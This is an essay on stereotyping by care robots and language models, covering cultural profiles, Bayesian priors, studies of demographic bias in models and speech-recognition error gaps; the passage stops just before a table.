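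In her 2025 book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly concludes that no single objection covers every case. In *Book Review* (2026), the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot describes this position as a radical pluralism in which prejudice, harm, disrespect and inequality tend to occur together but need not. Puddifoot objects that this gives people who disagree about a case no way to settle it. The problem could easily arise in a care home, where one Indian resident may be charmed when a robot says "Namaste" and her neighbour may find it patronising. The robot's designer can't use a theory of stereotyping to predict how each resident will react.

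### The argument for cultural profiles

The case for starting from a profile has four premises:

1. The robot must act before it knows the person.
2. Background carries information about preferences.
3. A better-informed first guess serves the user better.
4. If the guess is wrong, the robot will correct it.

A robot has to act on the first day, before it knows the person, but a critic could object that it doesn't have to guess about culture, because it could say hello and ask. In medicine, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García argued for something like this in 1998, calling it "cultural humility". They wanted clinicians to keep examining their own assumptions, reduce the imbalance of power between themselves and their patients, and learn from patients what their culture means to them. They describe a nurse who dismissed a Latina patient's moans after surgery because she had come away from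 a course in cross-cultural medicine believing that Hispanic patients exaggerate their pain.

Defenders of profiles can reply that a robot must guess which language, volume and form of address to use before it can ask anything. A resident with advanced dementia may not be able to answer, and few people of 82 would sit through fifty questions. This is a good reply for the robot's manner and for residents who cannot speak for themselves. It is a much weaker justification for guesses about films and songs, because a robot can ask Mrs Mehta what she would like to hear without a theory of Indian taste. Lippert-Rasmussen's rule leads to the same conclusion, because information the robot could get by asking one question is reasonably available.

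Background carries information about preferences. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, agree that culture matters in diagnosis and care, but they object that nobody can define cultural competency precisely enough to put it into practice in clinical training, and that robust evaluation does not support the large claims people make for it. This imprecision is even more awkward for programmers, who have to enter a number. Anthropologists have also complained, as Jenks (2011) summarises, that cultural competence training treats culture as fixed, confuses it with race and ethnicity, finds it only in exotic "Others", and ends up blaming patients' differences for their poorer health. CARESSES avoided treating culture as something only "Others" have by including a profile for the English, but its profiles were also fixed.

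A cultural profile does not have to be precise to help a robot choose, and first language, diet and festivals surely do vary with background. The main weakness of relying on a profile is that it becomes less useful as the robot learns more about the person. Once the robot knows that Mrs Mehta is not religious and has lived in Leicester for fifty years, the Indian profile may add very little.

An accurate profile can even make the robot's judgement worse. According to Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, Puddifoot argues that whether applying a stereotype makes a judgement about someone more accurate depends on several factors, not just on whether the stereotype reflects reality. Suppose Mrs Mehta mumbles something when the robot offers a song, and the software uses the profile to interpret the mumble as a yes. The robot then has a false record of her answer, even though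 the profile's figure for her group is correct.

Even if a better-informed first guess serves users better on average, the benefits and harms fall on different people. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* discusses employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men of a certain age give up promising careers for family reasons. This harms the ambitious woman who never considered leaving. The stakes are lower with a cultural profile, but residents who don't fit it similarly have a worse first week, while those who do have a better one.

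Even an accurate picture of a group does not guarantee tact. Blum imagines Mary, who has a well-informed and varied picture of the Japanese but constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese. Noriko, who is also a lawyer and a daughter, feels that Mary does not see her as an individual. A robot with an excellent profile of Japanese culture could make a Japanese user feel the same way.

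Blum also gives the best reply to these objections, that ignoring someone's background can hurt too. In another of his examples, a man of Caribbean origin feels slighted because a colleague seems unaware that African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans differ. People want others to acknowledge their groups as well as their individuality. A resident who has celebrated Diwali all her life may feel overlooked if her robot never mentions it.

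It is less risky to use group figures as a reason to collect more evidence about a person than as a substitute for that evidence. Blum notes that Latino students have had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher would be wrong to treat a particular Latino student as a likely dropout, but may be right to watch for early signs of trouble. Similarly, if a designer knows that speech recognition makes more errors on Gujarati-accented English, the robot could check more often that it has heard Mrs Mehta correctly.

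So far, little evidence shows that a culturally informed start does serve users better, and the CARESSES trial did not settle the matter.

### How long a wrong guess lasts

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, since a bad first guess matters much less if the robot soon drops it. How soon the robot drops the guess depends on how it stores it.

One common method is to represent the chance that a resident will enjoy an offer with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible value is. The starting curve is called a prior. The prior Beta(8, 2) has the same effect as eight earlier acceptances and two refusals. Its average is 0.8, and it matches the earlier formula for Mrs Mehta with *g* = 0.8 and *k* = 10. A robot without a profile might start from Beta(1, 1), a flat curve on which every value is equally plausible and the average is 0.5.

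The earlier example had Mrs Mehta refuse every time. Suppose instead that she enjoys devotional songs one time in five, perhaps when the robot happens on a tune that her mother used to sing, and that she answers honestly. After *n* offers she will have accepted 0.2*n* on average, so the robot's expected estimate is

(8 + 0.2*n*) / (10 + *n*)

After ten offers this is 10/20, or one half, and it drops below one half only after the eleventh. With the flat prior, the expected estimate is (1 + 0.2*n*) / (2 + *n*), which falls to 0.4 after one offer.

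The table compares her with a resident who fits the profile and enjoys the songs four times in five.

| Offers so far | Enjoys 20%, profile prior | Enjoys 20%, flat prior | Enjoys 80%, profile prior | Enjoys 80%, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

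At two or three sessions a week, with one offer in each, eleven offers take four or five weeks, and Mrs Mehta will dislike about nine of them. The estimate will still be above one half if she happens to enjoy three or more of the eleven, which has a probability of about 38 per cent.

The strong prior helps the resident who fits, because the robot is right from the start and doesn't overreact to a refusal. If she turns down the first offer because she is tired, its estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.73. With the flat prior it would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, and a robot that dropped any topic below one half would stop offering her favourite songs. Since she turns down one offer in five, this would happen to one in five residents like her on the first day.

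Giving the group average the weight of ten imaginary answers assumes that the members of the group are very alike. If Beta(8, 2) described older Gujaratis accurately, only about one in 50,000 would enjoy devotional songs as rarely as Mrs Mehta does, and only 2 per cent would enjoy them less than half the time. An average of 0.8 does not imply that people are this similar. The average would be the same if eight in ten people almost always wanted the songs and the other two almost never did, but then a single answer would be nearly enough for the robot to tell which kind of person it was talking to.

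Blum's complaint that stereotypes hide variety within a group therefore applies literally to this number. The prior pulls the robot's estimate of each individual towards the typical member. This effect is called homogenisation, and researchers have also measured it in language models. A designer who knows only the group's average has no basis for choosing a weight of ten. To choose well, she needs data on how much members differ. Without them, a small weight is safer. With the same average and a weight of two, the expected estimate falls below one half after the third offer.

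Even then, the robot has learned only about devotional songs. Suppose it always offers whatever has the highest estimate, and the profile puts brass bands at 0.3. The expected estimate for songs drops below 0.3 only after more than fifty offers, or about five months. If the profile puts brass bands at 0.2 or less, the expected estimate for songs never drops below it, because Mrs Mehta enjoys one song in five, and the robot never learns whether she loves brass bands. CARESSES reduced this risk by using a weighted random choice of topics.

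Andriella and colleagues recommend that robots keep exploring for as long as they are in use by trying alternatives, introducing new material and asking about inferences that may be out of date. They advise introducing novelty gradually, and with a caregiver's help where appropriate, for people who find unpredictability stressful, such as some autistic children. The same caution seems sensible for many people with dementia.

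But random exploration is much slower than asking her. If the robot spends one session in five on something outside the profile, chosen at random from ten options, brass bands will come up about once in fifty sessions.

### How guesses harden

These calculations assume that Mrs Mehta answers honestly, but people often accept things they do not want. If she accepts half of the songs she does not want, out of politeness or because refusing is tiring, the robot records an acceptance rate of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Its estimate then settles at about 0.6 and stays there however many offers it makes. If she accepts even three in eight unwanted songs, the expected estimate never falls below one half, and the fourth premise is false.

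Andriella and colleagues describe how a robot's own behaviour can produce responses that confirm its model of the user. If it keeps simplifying tasks for someone, or avoids disagreeing with her, she may respond in ways that fit the treatment, and the robot then records her response as evidence. This can happen with any wrong guess, even one about somebody's bedtime, but a stereotype can supply the first guess, and the loop can then reinforce it. Andriella and colleagues compare the process to filter bubbles in recommender systems, where such effects are well documented. Their account explains how the process could work in robots, but how often it happens in care homes is not yet known.

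The robot's own accuracy score can make the problem look like progress. Suppose Mrs Mehta enjoys one in five of the robot's songs throughout, but also goes along with half of the unwanted ones in the first month and three quarters of them by the third. Her acceptance rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the robot predicts a yes every time, its accuracy rises by the same amount, and anyone looking at the figures would conclude that it was learning her tastes.

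Andriella and colleagues conclude that a system cannot find this fault by checking its own predictions. Outsiders have to examine whether the model represents the person accurately and how wide a range of behaviour it still allows. In Mrs Mehta's case, someone could count the different activities the robot offered her in a month, or ask her about the songs while the robot was out of the room.

The error can also affect later users. When a home retires a robot or gives it to someone else, its old user models may go to the next user, or the manufacturer may build them into the default settings. Andriella and colleagues warn that this carries assumptions fitted to one person at one time into situations where nobody has tested them. They therefore regard resetting old models as protection against bias as well as a privacy measure.

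A rough calculation shows how careless reuse of residents' answers could make the profile hard to correct. If ten residents like Mrs Mehta each had fifty recorded offers and a 60 per cent acceptance rate, and a designer simply added their answers to the profile, the prior would become Beta(308, 202). Its average of 0.60 looks more cautious than 0.8, but it has the weight of 510 answers. A new resident who refused every offer would have to do so 107 times before the estimate fell below one half, because the designer has treated a large amount of data about a group as certainty about each person in it.

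### Whether a biased robot affects what people think

A stereotyping robot might also influence the people around it. Hitron, Morag and Erel (2023), in *Implications of AI Bias in HRI*, tested this for gender. They put 66 students, with a mean age of 24, in 33 pairs of one man and one woman. Each pair debated the regulation of television content for about three and a half minutes. A small robot without a human shape moderated by turning towards whoever was to speak, then indicated the winner at the end. The researchers told the students that the robot had learned from many real debates between humans, but it actually followed a script.

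In one version, the robot gave the man two minutes and the woman 65 seconds, and chose the man as the winner. A second version reversed the times and the winner, and a third gave both equal time and declared a tie. Afterwards the students took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. If someone sorts faster when leadership words share a key with men's names than with women's names, this counts as a sign of stereotypical thinking.

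After the debate with the robot that favoured men, students were on average 171 milliseconds faster with the stereotypical pairing. After the even-handed robot, the difference was 73 milliseconds. After the robot that favoured women, students were 31 milliseconds faster with the counter-stereotypical pairing, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Hitron and colleagues conclude that a biased robot can strengthen stereotypes and that a robot with the opposite bias can counteract them. The evidence is fairly weak. The comparisons with the even-handed robot only just reached significance, at p = .04 for the robot that favoured men and p = .05 for the one that favoured women. The analysis also appears to treat the students as 66 independent cases, although each pair shared a debate. The students took the test only once, straight after the debate, so the groups may have differed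 from the start, and the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted a day or influenced anyone's behaviour.

It also provides no direct evidence about ethnicity, older people or care, and a moderator that cuts women short differs from a companion that suggests Indian films. Still, one finding gives reason to doubt that users will report unfair treatment. Most students who met one of the biased robots called it fair or objective. Only four of the 66 attributed its behaviour to bias, and all four had met the robot that favoured women. The students could compare their own treatment with that of the person sitting next to them, which a resident alone with a care robot cannot do.

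## Stereotypes in the language models that drive newer robots

The designers of the CARESSES robot wrote down everything it assumed about Indian users, so anyone who disagreed with an entry could find and change it. A robot that uses a large language model to talk has no such entries. The model is trained on enormous amounts of text, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given a prompt that contains the designer's instructions and the conversation so far.

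Describing the user as a "Bangladeshi person" in the prompt can shift the probability of every word the language model then generates. The robot may change its topics, the length of its sentences, what it suggests for lunch and how firmly it reminds the user to take her tablets. Nobody decided on these changes and they aren't written in the code, so a designer can find them only by running the robot with and without the label and comparing the results.

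When a user clearly said no to a topic, CARESSES set that topic's likelihood to zero. With a language model, the user's no only adds a few words to the prompt, which still contains the label for the user's background.

### GPT-4o as a caregiver

*Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025) looks for such changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korpan told the model that it was a caregiving robot for a certain kind of person, and asked for its characteristics, its responsibilities and a typical scenario. The prompt was run with 138 different labels for the person, such as "person with dementia", and once with no label for comparison.

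| Labels | Words | Words per sentence | Sentiment | Similarity to the unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (41 labels) | 750 | 16.7 | 0.153 | 0.257 |
| Disability (31) | 732 | 16.8 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| Gender, sex and sexuality (25) | 715 | 18.6 | 0.145 | 0.196 |
| Race, ethnicity and nationality (41) | 723 | 18.9 | 0.153 | 0.160 |

The last column shows how similar the words in two texts are, with more weight given to words that few of the texts contain. Scores range from 0, for two texts with no words in common, to 1, for two with the same words in the same proportions. By this measure, the texts for race, ethnicity and nationality were the least like the unlabelled one. Korpan also used software to sort all the texts into four clusters, one of which consisted entirely of racial and ethnic labels. A second method, which compares meaning instead of vocabulary, produced a similar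 cluster. However, many of the nationality labels were in the same cluster as the unlabelled text.

The model produces clearly different text for "caregiving robot for a Black person" than for "caregiving robot". Korpan suggests that this could reflect cultural detail or "othering", setting a group apart from what counts as normal. The similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a text that mentions halal meals will differ from the unlabelled text, and so will one full of clichés. The texts for babies were the least similar of all the subcategories, but it is not bias for a robot to have different duties towards a newborn.

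The similarity score is also biased towards finding a difference. A text about a Bangladeshi person will probably repeat the word "Bangladeshi", which the unlabelled text lacks. That word counts heavily because few other texts contain it, so the score would drop even if the two robots gave identical care.

The other columns are even less informative about care. Texts about race, ethnicity and nationality were as positive in tone as those about age, and on average only 27 words shorter. Their sentences were longer, which Korpan takes as a sign of more detailed description, though long sentences can be padding. Sentiment scores are also a poor measure of care, because a robot that talks honestly with a grieving widow will use sad words.

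There was also only one unlabelled text, and Korpan mentions no repeats for the labelled ones. Language models usually give a different answer each time. Averaging over 41 labels smooths out much of this variation, but the unlabelled side of the comparison depends on a single text. If GPT-4o happened to base that text on an elderly user, the age labels would look closer to "neutral" than they are. A second unlabelled text would have helped a great deal by showing how similar two of them can be. If they scored 0.25 against each other, the age labels would have made almost no difference.

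### Predicting a person's values from a profile

A better test would compare a model's assumptions about people with those people's actual views. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, did this with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as the importance of friends and trust in elections. They had seven language models answer 55 of the survey's questions in three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the respondent. In the second, it had a profile with items such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it had a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which the same facts came up in passing.

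Let *P* be a person's own 55 answers, *M* the model's answers for her, and *C* the centre of her group, meaning the group's median answer to each question. The two main measures are

value alignment = the average over all people of *r*(*M*, *P*)

homogenisation rate = the share of people for whom *d*(*M*, *C*) < *d*(*P*, *C*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two sets of answers, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and *d* is the straight-line distance between them. The homogenisation rate is therefore the share of people whom the model places closer to the middle of their group than they really are. Zhong and colleagues averaged it over six ways of grouping people, such as by age or by continent. Their human baseline is about 50 per cent, which is the rate when a randomly chosen member of the same group answers in the model's place.

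A low homogenisation rate can mean that a model captures individual differences or that its guesses are far off. Suppose a survey has two questions, each answered from 1 to 10. Mrs Mehta's group has its centre at (7, 7), and she answers (3, 9), which is 4.5 away from it. A model that guesses (6, 7) is only 1 away from the centre, so it has homogenised her. A model that guesses (7, 1) is 6 away from the centre, so it has not. But the first guess misses her real answers by 3.6 and the second by 8.9.

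The table gives the results. The two figures for alignment with a conversation are for careers and investments.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
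| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles improved alignment in five of the seven models, and those five also homogenised more people than the human baseline did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by replacing individuals with the typical member of their group.

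To check that the pull was towards people's own groups, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. In the same five models, the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates for all six groupings, but a significant difference can be small. GPT-5.1's real rate was on average 5.43 standard deviations above its shuffled rates, which would be about nine percentage points if the shuffled rates varied as much as the share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. In that case, most of the gap between 50 and 80.8 per cent would be a pull towards the middle of the whole sample, because shuffled groups all have roughly the same centre. A model could produce that pull by giving everyone moderate answers.

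The profiles also left out ethnicity and nationality. The closest details were continent and immigration status, so Mrs Mehta's profile would have described her as an immigrant in Europe. The experiment is good evidence of how models use demographic labels in general, but it did not test ethnicity or nationality, which matter most here.

### Whether a guess near the centre is a mistake

A critic could reply that a model with nothing but a profile ought to guess near the centre of the group. Suppose the answers to a question have the mean *μ* and the variance *V* within a group, and the model guesses *m* for every member. Its average squared error is

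*V* + (*μ* − *m*)²

which is smallest when *m* equals *μ*. A statistician who knew the group perfectly, and nothing else, would give the average every time. Nearly everyone would then count as homogenised. Someone who answered like a randomly chosen member of the group would match the human baseline of 50 per cent, but with an average squared error of 2*V*, twice as large. Zhong and colleagues use medians and correlations instead of means and squared errors, so the formula does not carry over exactly, but the reasoning does.

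This objection explains away much of the finding. It explains why the most accurate models homogenise most, which Zhong and colleagues call a paradox. It also means that a high rate in the profile condition is not stereotyping in the sense of ignoring evidence about a person, because the model had no such evidence.

Accurate knowledge of group averages does not explain other results. When given a profile, Qwen2.5-7B homogenised 69 per cent of people and its alignment fell from 0.599 to 0.550, so the label pulled its answers towards the group and made them worse. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, whereas a guesser who knew the true averages would reproduce them at about their real size. The excess was only 3 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, but between 40 and 46 per cent for three others and 77 per cent for QwQ-32B. GPT-5.1 slightly understated the differences.

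The drop in GPT-5.1's rate from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent is relevant to care robots, which have conversations rather than survey profiles to learn from. The model moved away from the centre of the group but got no closer to the individual. With a conversation, its alignment was 0.539 or 0.574, lower than the 0.584 it achieved when it knew nothing about the person. These figures give little support for Zhong and colleagues' recommendation that designers let a system build up a history with each user instead of storing labels.

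This may be because another model, GPT-5, played the user in the conversations, working from the respondent's profile. It invented anything that went beyond the profile, so those details could not show what the real respondent thought. The researchers also tried 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, and three of the four models moved further from the group centres. That test measured distance from the centre but not whether the answers were right.

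The amount of conversation needed to reduce homogenisation varied widely between models. In a test with 200 career conversations, GPT-5.1 still homogenised 80.5 per cent of people after three turns, but only 23.6 per cent after five. Qwen2.5-72B still homogenised 72.9 per cent after five. A robot's first few exchanges with a new resident may therefore do little to reduce its reliance on a label, depending on the model it uses.

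Zhong and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is relevant to robots that store a background label alongside what they have learned about a person. They kept the profile in GPT-5.1's prompt and added statements based on the respondent's own survey answers, for example that she strongly valued family. Homogenisation rose from 81.4 to 93.3 per cent. They suspect that such statements act as further clues to the person's group. They give no alignment figure for this test, so the model may still have become more accurate. However, evidence about a person does not automatically displace the group figure in a language model, whereas it did in CARESSES.

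### When the model has the wrong picture of a group

The statistician's defence works only if the model correctly estimates what is typical of the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this by comparing the ratings of 23 models with those of 971 people, who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. The models rated the same texts, first without a profile and then as, for example, a Black person or a woman with a degree.

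Without a profile, the models' ratings matched those of White and college-educated people best. In "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, adding a profile moved the ratings closer to those of the group it named, whichever group that was. In models with further training to follow instructions, the kind a talking robot would normally need, the effect depended on the group. Adding the label "White" moved the ratings slightly closer to those of White raters, but adding "Black" moved them further from those of Black raters.

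The models' errors suggest exaggerated stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the label "Black" raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times as much. Women's offensiveness ratings were close to average, but the label "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found workplace emails slightly less polite than others did, but the label "Asian" made the models rate them as more polite. A care robot that relied on such a model to judge how an Asian resident would take a remark would adjust in the wrong direction.

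These averages are small and come from English texts and only three broad racial categories. They still weaken the case for putting a label in the prompt, because accuracy fell for some of the groups that such labels are supposed to help.

Nationality has a similar effect on the emotions that models attribute to people. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four small or older models to answer as a person from each of 110 countries, and asked what that person would feel in 7,665 situations. The situations were the same for every country, so any difference between countries came from the stated nationality. The models chose shame more often for countries in Asia and the Pacific, and fear and joy more often for African countries. One model predicted that an American would feel anger after a big fight with her parents, while a Zambian would feel sadness.

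The situations came from a survey in which people in 16 countries described events in their own lives and what they felt. For joy, the models named the right emotion in at least 85 per cent of cases in every country. For shame, accuracy ranged from 20 per cent in Australia and the United States to 65 per cent in Malawi, so the models were not simply worse at understanding people outside the West. Some of the errors probably arise because shame is hard to tell from guilt in a one-sentence description. Kamruzzaman and colleagues would have to compare these scores with the accuracy of the same models without a nationality to show how much harm the label itself does.

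The stereotypes are clearer in the models' explanations. When one model was prompted to imagine an Indian arguing with a spouse about a new house, it selected frustration, and its explanation was that heated discussions were to be expected in India because of cultural and family expectations. If Mrs Mehta told a robot that used such a model about a quarrel with her son, it might treat the quarrel as normal for an Indian family and not ask whether she was all right.

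### From words to actions

A language model can also choose what a robot does. In a method called SayCan, the designer gives the robot a list of possible actions, and the model calculates how likely each one is as a continuation of the prompt. If the robot can perform all of them equally well, it picks

the action *a* with the highest *p*(*a* | prompt)

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, used this method to test the models GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on choices such as how far to stand from someone and what face to make on seeing them. Each prompt included a label describing the person. In a real robot, a designer might add such a label deliberately, or the software might add one it had picked up from a conversation or guessed from a camera image.

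Mistral-7B chose disgust as the robot's expression toward people labelled "Iraqi", "Muslim", "Jewish" or "Christian", fear toward an Arab person, and sadness toward anyone labelled "old" or "elderly". A robot that followed these choices in a care home would look sad at elderly residents. The model also kept the robot far from Jewish people and atheists.

GPT-3.5 made fewer such choices, but it made them with great confidence. It predicted, with a probability of at least 0.8, that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but did not predict this for a "Romani" person's room. Both words refer to the same people, many of whom regard "Gypsy" as a slur. The model was evidently reproducing each word's associations in its training text, so a robot's behaviour could depend on which word a nurse typed into a form.

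The study built on *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, a 2022 paper led by Andrew Hundt. That team tested an existing robot program that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. The program recognised pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of people of other races, and picked out women as "doctors" less often than it did men.

Both models in the 2024 study are long outdated, and the study used no physical robot. The prompts also forced a choice in situations where a sensible system would have no reason to consider someone's religion. This is a limitation of the test, but Azeem and colleagues deliberately used labels that were irrelevant to the task, because a carelessly designed system that puts everything it has guessed about a person into the prompt would include such labels too.

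### Imitating the way a user talks

Language models make it easy to adapt how a robot speaks as well as what it says. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested whether people like this. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details in them. They received written suggestions in standard American English for one video and in African American English for the other. GPT-4 had translated the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five checkers recognised as African American English.

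Participants preferred the assistant that used standard English to the one that talked like them, contrary to what Basoah and colleagues had expected. They also trusted it more, accepted more of its suggestions and found it less frustrating. Most of these differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations, but the overall preference was larger, at 0.44. Some participants thought the imitation sounded like a joke, and one disliked AI using such language if its programmers were not Black. Others enjoyed it, and one said the answers "felt more like me talking".

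Factual questions may be a poor setting for dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who wanted to decide for themselves when a model should use African American English. They tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. A chat with a companion robot is informal, so the first study does not show that the robot's users would object to dialect. Together, the two studies support starting with standard speech and changing it when the user asks. Having a robot adopt a Gujarati accent for Mrs Mehta without asking her would be a considerable risk.

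A designer can have the model write in the user's own language, or keep the conversation in English and tell the model to answer as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared these approaches using 600 requests for advice about friends, family, relationships and work. They used eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve languages besides English.

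The "native speakers" used warmer words but gave less concrete advice and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. They also recommended confrontation more often when they had to choose a course of action. Won and Hu did not ask real speakers which version they recognised as their own, and another model scored most of these qualities. Still, the results show that adding "as a Korean" to an English prompt cannot replace writing the prompt in Korean.

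These models may more generally tend to produce responses with extra warmth and less substance. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI that supports family caregivers, cites research in which users who presented themselves as patients or caregivers received 17 per cent more supportive language and 19 per cent less specific knowledge than professionals did.

### Taking the label out

Leaving a user's background out of the prompt, the simplest remedy, does not make a model neutral. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models given no profile already lean towards the judgements of White, college-educated people. *InvisibleBench* shows how such a default can sound, such as telling someone from a close-knit family that she needs to set boundaries, or recommending paid respite care as if everyone could afford it.

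A robot that processes speech may infer a user's age or gender from their voice without being told. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process speech directly and can often make this inference. The models showed stereotypical behaviour towards women and older speakers. Much of this behaviour remained when the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript, which suggests that it came from the underlying text model. Stating the person's age or gender in the prompt made the models better at suitable adaptations, such as pitching an answer at a child or an adult, but also strengthened the stereotypes.

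The study did not examine ethnic stereotypes, though an accent could presumably act as a label in the same way. Ambilduke and colleagues consider adapting to a user's age or gender desirable only if the user has asked for it. By that rule, a care robot could discuss Diwali with Mrs Mehta if she had brought it up or asked for something that suited her background, but not just because of her name or accent.

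None of these studies tested a robot with older people, so it is uncertain how much of the bias would reach a resident. A robot's other software may filter out some remarks, and a resident who knows the robot may not be bothered by others. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) tested something closer to real interaction, with fairly encouraging results. People from different cultures judged touches that a language model had designed to convey emotions between humans and robots. They generally recognised anger, fear, love and sympathy, but had more trouble with embarrassment, pride and envy. They also found it more acceptable for a person to touch a robot than the reverse. Recognising an emotion is a modest test, however, because a resident might understand a sympathetic pat and still not want it.

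*Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) recommends testing any language model in a robot for bias before and during use, including bias related to combinations of characteristics. It lists nationality and religion among the characteristics that have produced the worst behaviour. For a care robot, a useful test would run the same conversation many times with and without each label for the user's background, and compare what the robot offers, asks and leaves out. People must then judge which differences matter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) collected 506 cases in which a persona's social background changed an AI agent's everyday decisions. Crowdworkers who reviewed the cases noticed social implications in mundane choices, but sometimes accepted a familiar stereotype as realistic. A home that wants to know whether its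 robot stereotypes Gujarati residents should therefore include Gujarati people among the transcript reviewers.

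## Unequal service quality

If a robot mishears residents with a Gujarati accent more often than it mishears their neighbours, it serves them less well, even if nothing it says to them is stereotyped. Checking the robot's transcripts for stereotypes can miss this unfairness, because a transcript records what the robot heard, which may not be what the resident said.

A robot can serve some ethnic groups worse than others even if it has no data on anyone's background. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, trained a speech recogniser without data on speakers' ethnicity, then tested it on recordings of people in the United States who had reported theirs. Its error rate was 27.2 per cent for Black speakers and 13.7 per cent for Asian speakers. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, explain how such gaps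 arise. A model learns to do well on its training examples overall, so even without group labels, it fits the groups that supply most of the examples and does worse on the rest.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose Mrs Mehta says "I'd like some water, please" while the television is on. The robot has to detect that she is speaking, detect when she has finished, and turn the sound into text. *A Review of Challenges in Speech-based Conversational AI for Elderly Care* (2024) found speech recognition problems in all but one of the studies it covered. The causes included accent and dialect, as well as stuttering, long pauses and voices too quiet to activate the device. Many voice systems also listen for a fixed time, so they cut off people who speak slowly.

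Some robots estimate a user's mood from their face. If the software mistakes an old woman's neutral expression for sadness, the robot may try to console her when she only wants a drink.

Next, a language model interprets the text. If the recogniser has transcribed "water" as "order", the model will probably produce a sensible interpretation of "order", which makes the mistake hard to spot. The model can also interpret a perfect transcript poorly if it has learned little about how people like her express themselves.

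The robot may give a default reply or ask the user to repeat what they said. The default may suit some groups better than others. For example, advice to pay for respite care only helps people who can afford it.

Users also have to understand the robot's answer. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026), a paper on text-to-speech software, describes a care community in the United States where residents had trouble following a robot. The developers adapted its speech without slowing it uniformly, and ran a follow-up with 27 care home residents whose mean age was 83.5. The residents responded well to the robot overall, but the study did not compare groups. Someone who learned English as an adult might find fast synthetic speech even harder to follow.

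### Speech recognition by ethnicity and accent

Researchers have measured the hearing step far more thoroughly than the others. Their usual measure is the word error rate,

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the software replaces with a wrong one, *D* the number it drops, *I* the number it adds and *N* the number the person actually said. Writing "order" for "water" is one error in Mrs Mehta's five words, or 20 per cent.

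In the best-known study of racial gaps in speech recognition, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for White speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the systems had trouble with pronunciation and not just with vocabulary or grammar. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds two groups that such tests usually leave out. Across four commercial systems, error rates averaged 15 per cent for White speakers, 20 per cent for African Americans, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 per cent for Mexican Americans. However, the tests were run in 2022 with only four speakers per group.

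Speech recognisers have improved much since then. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine models on about 43,000 recordings. The table gives percentage word error rates for four of them. The figures by ethnicity come from people in the United States reading prompted sentences, and those by accent come from a separate collection of volunteers reading aloud.

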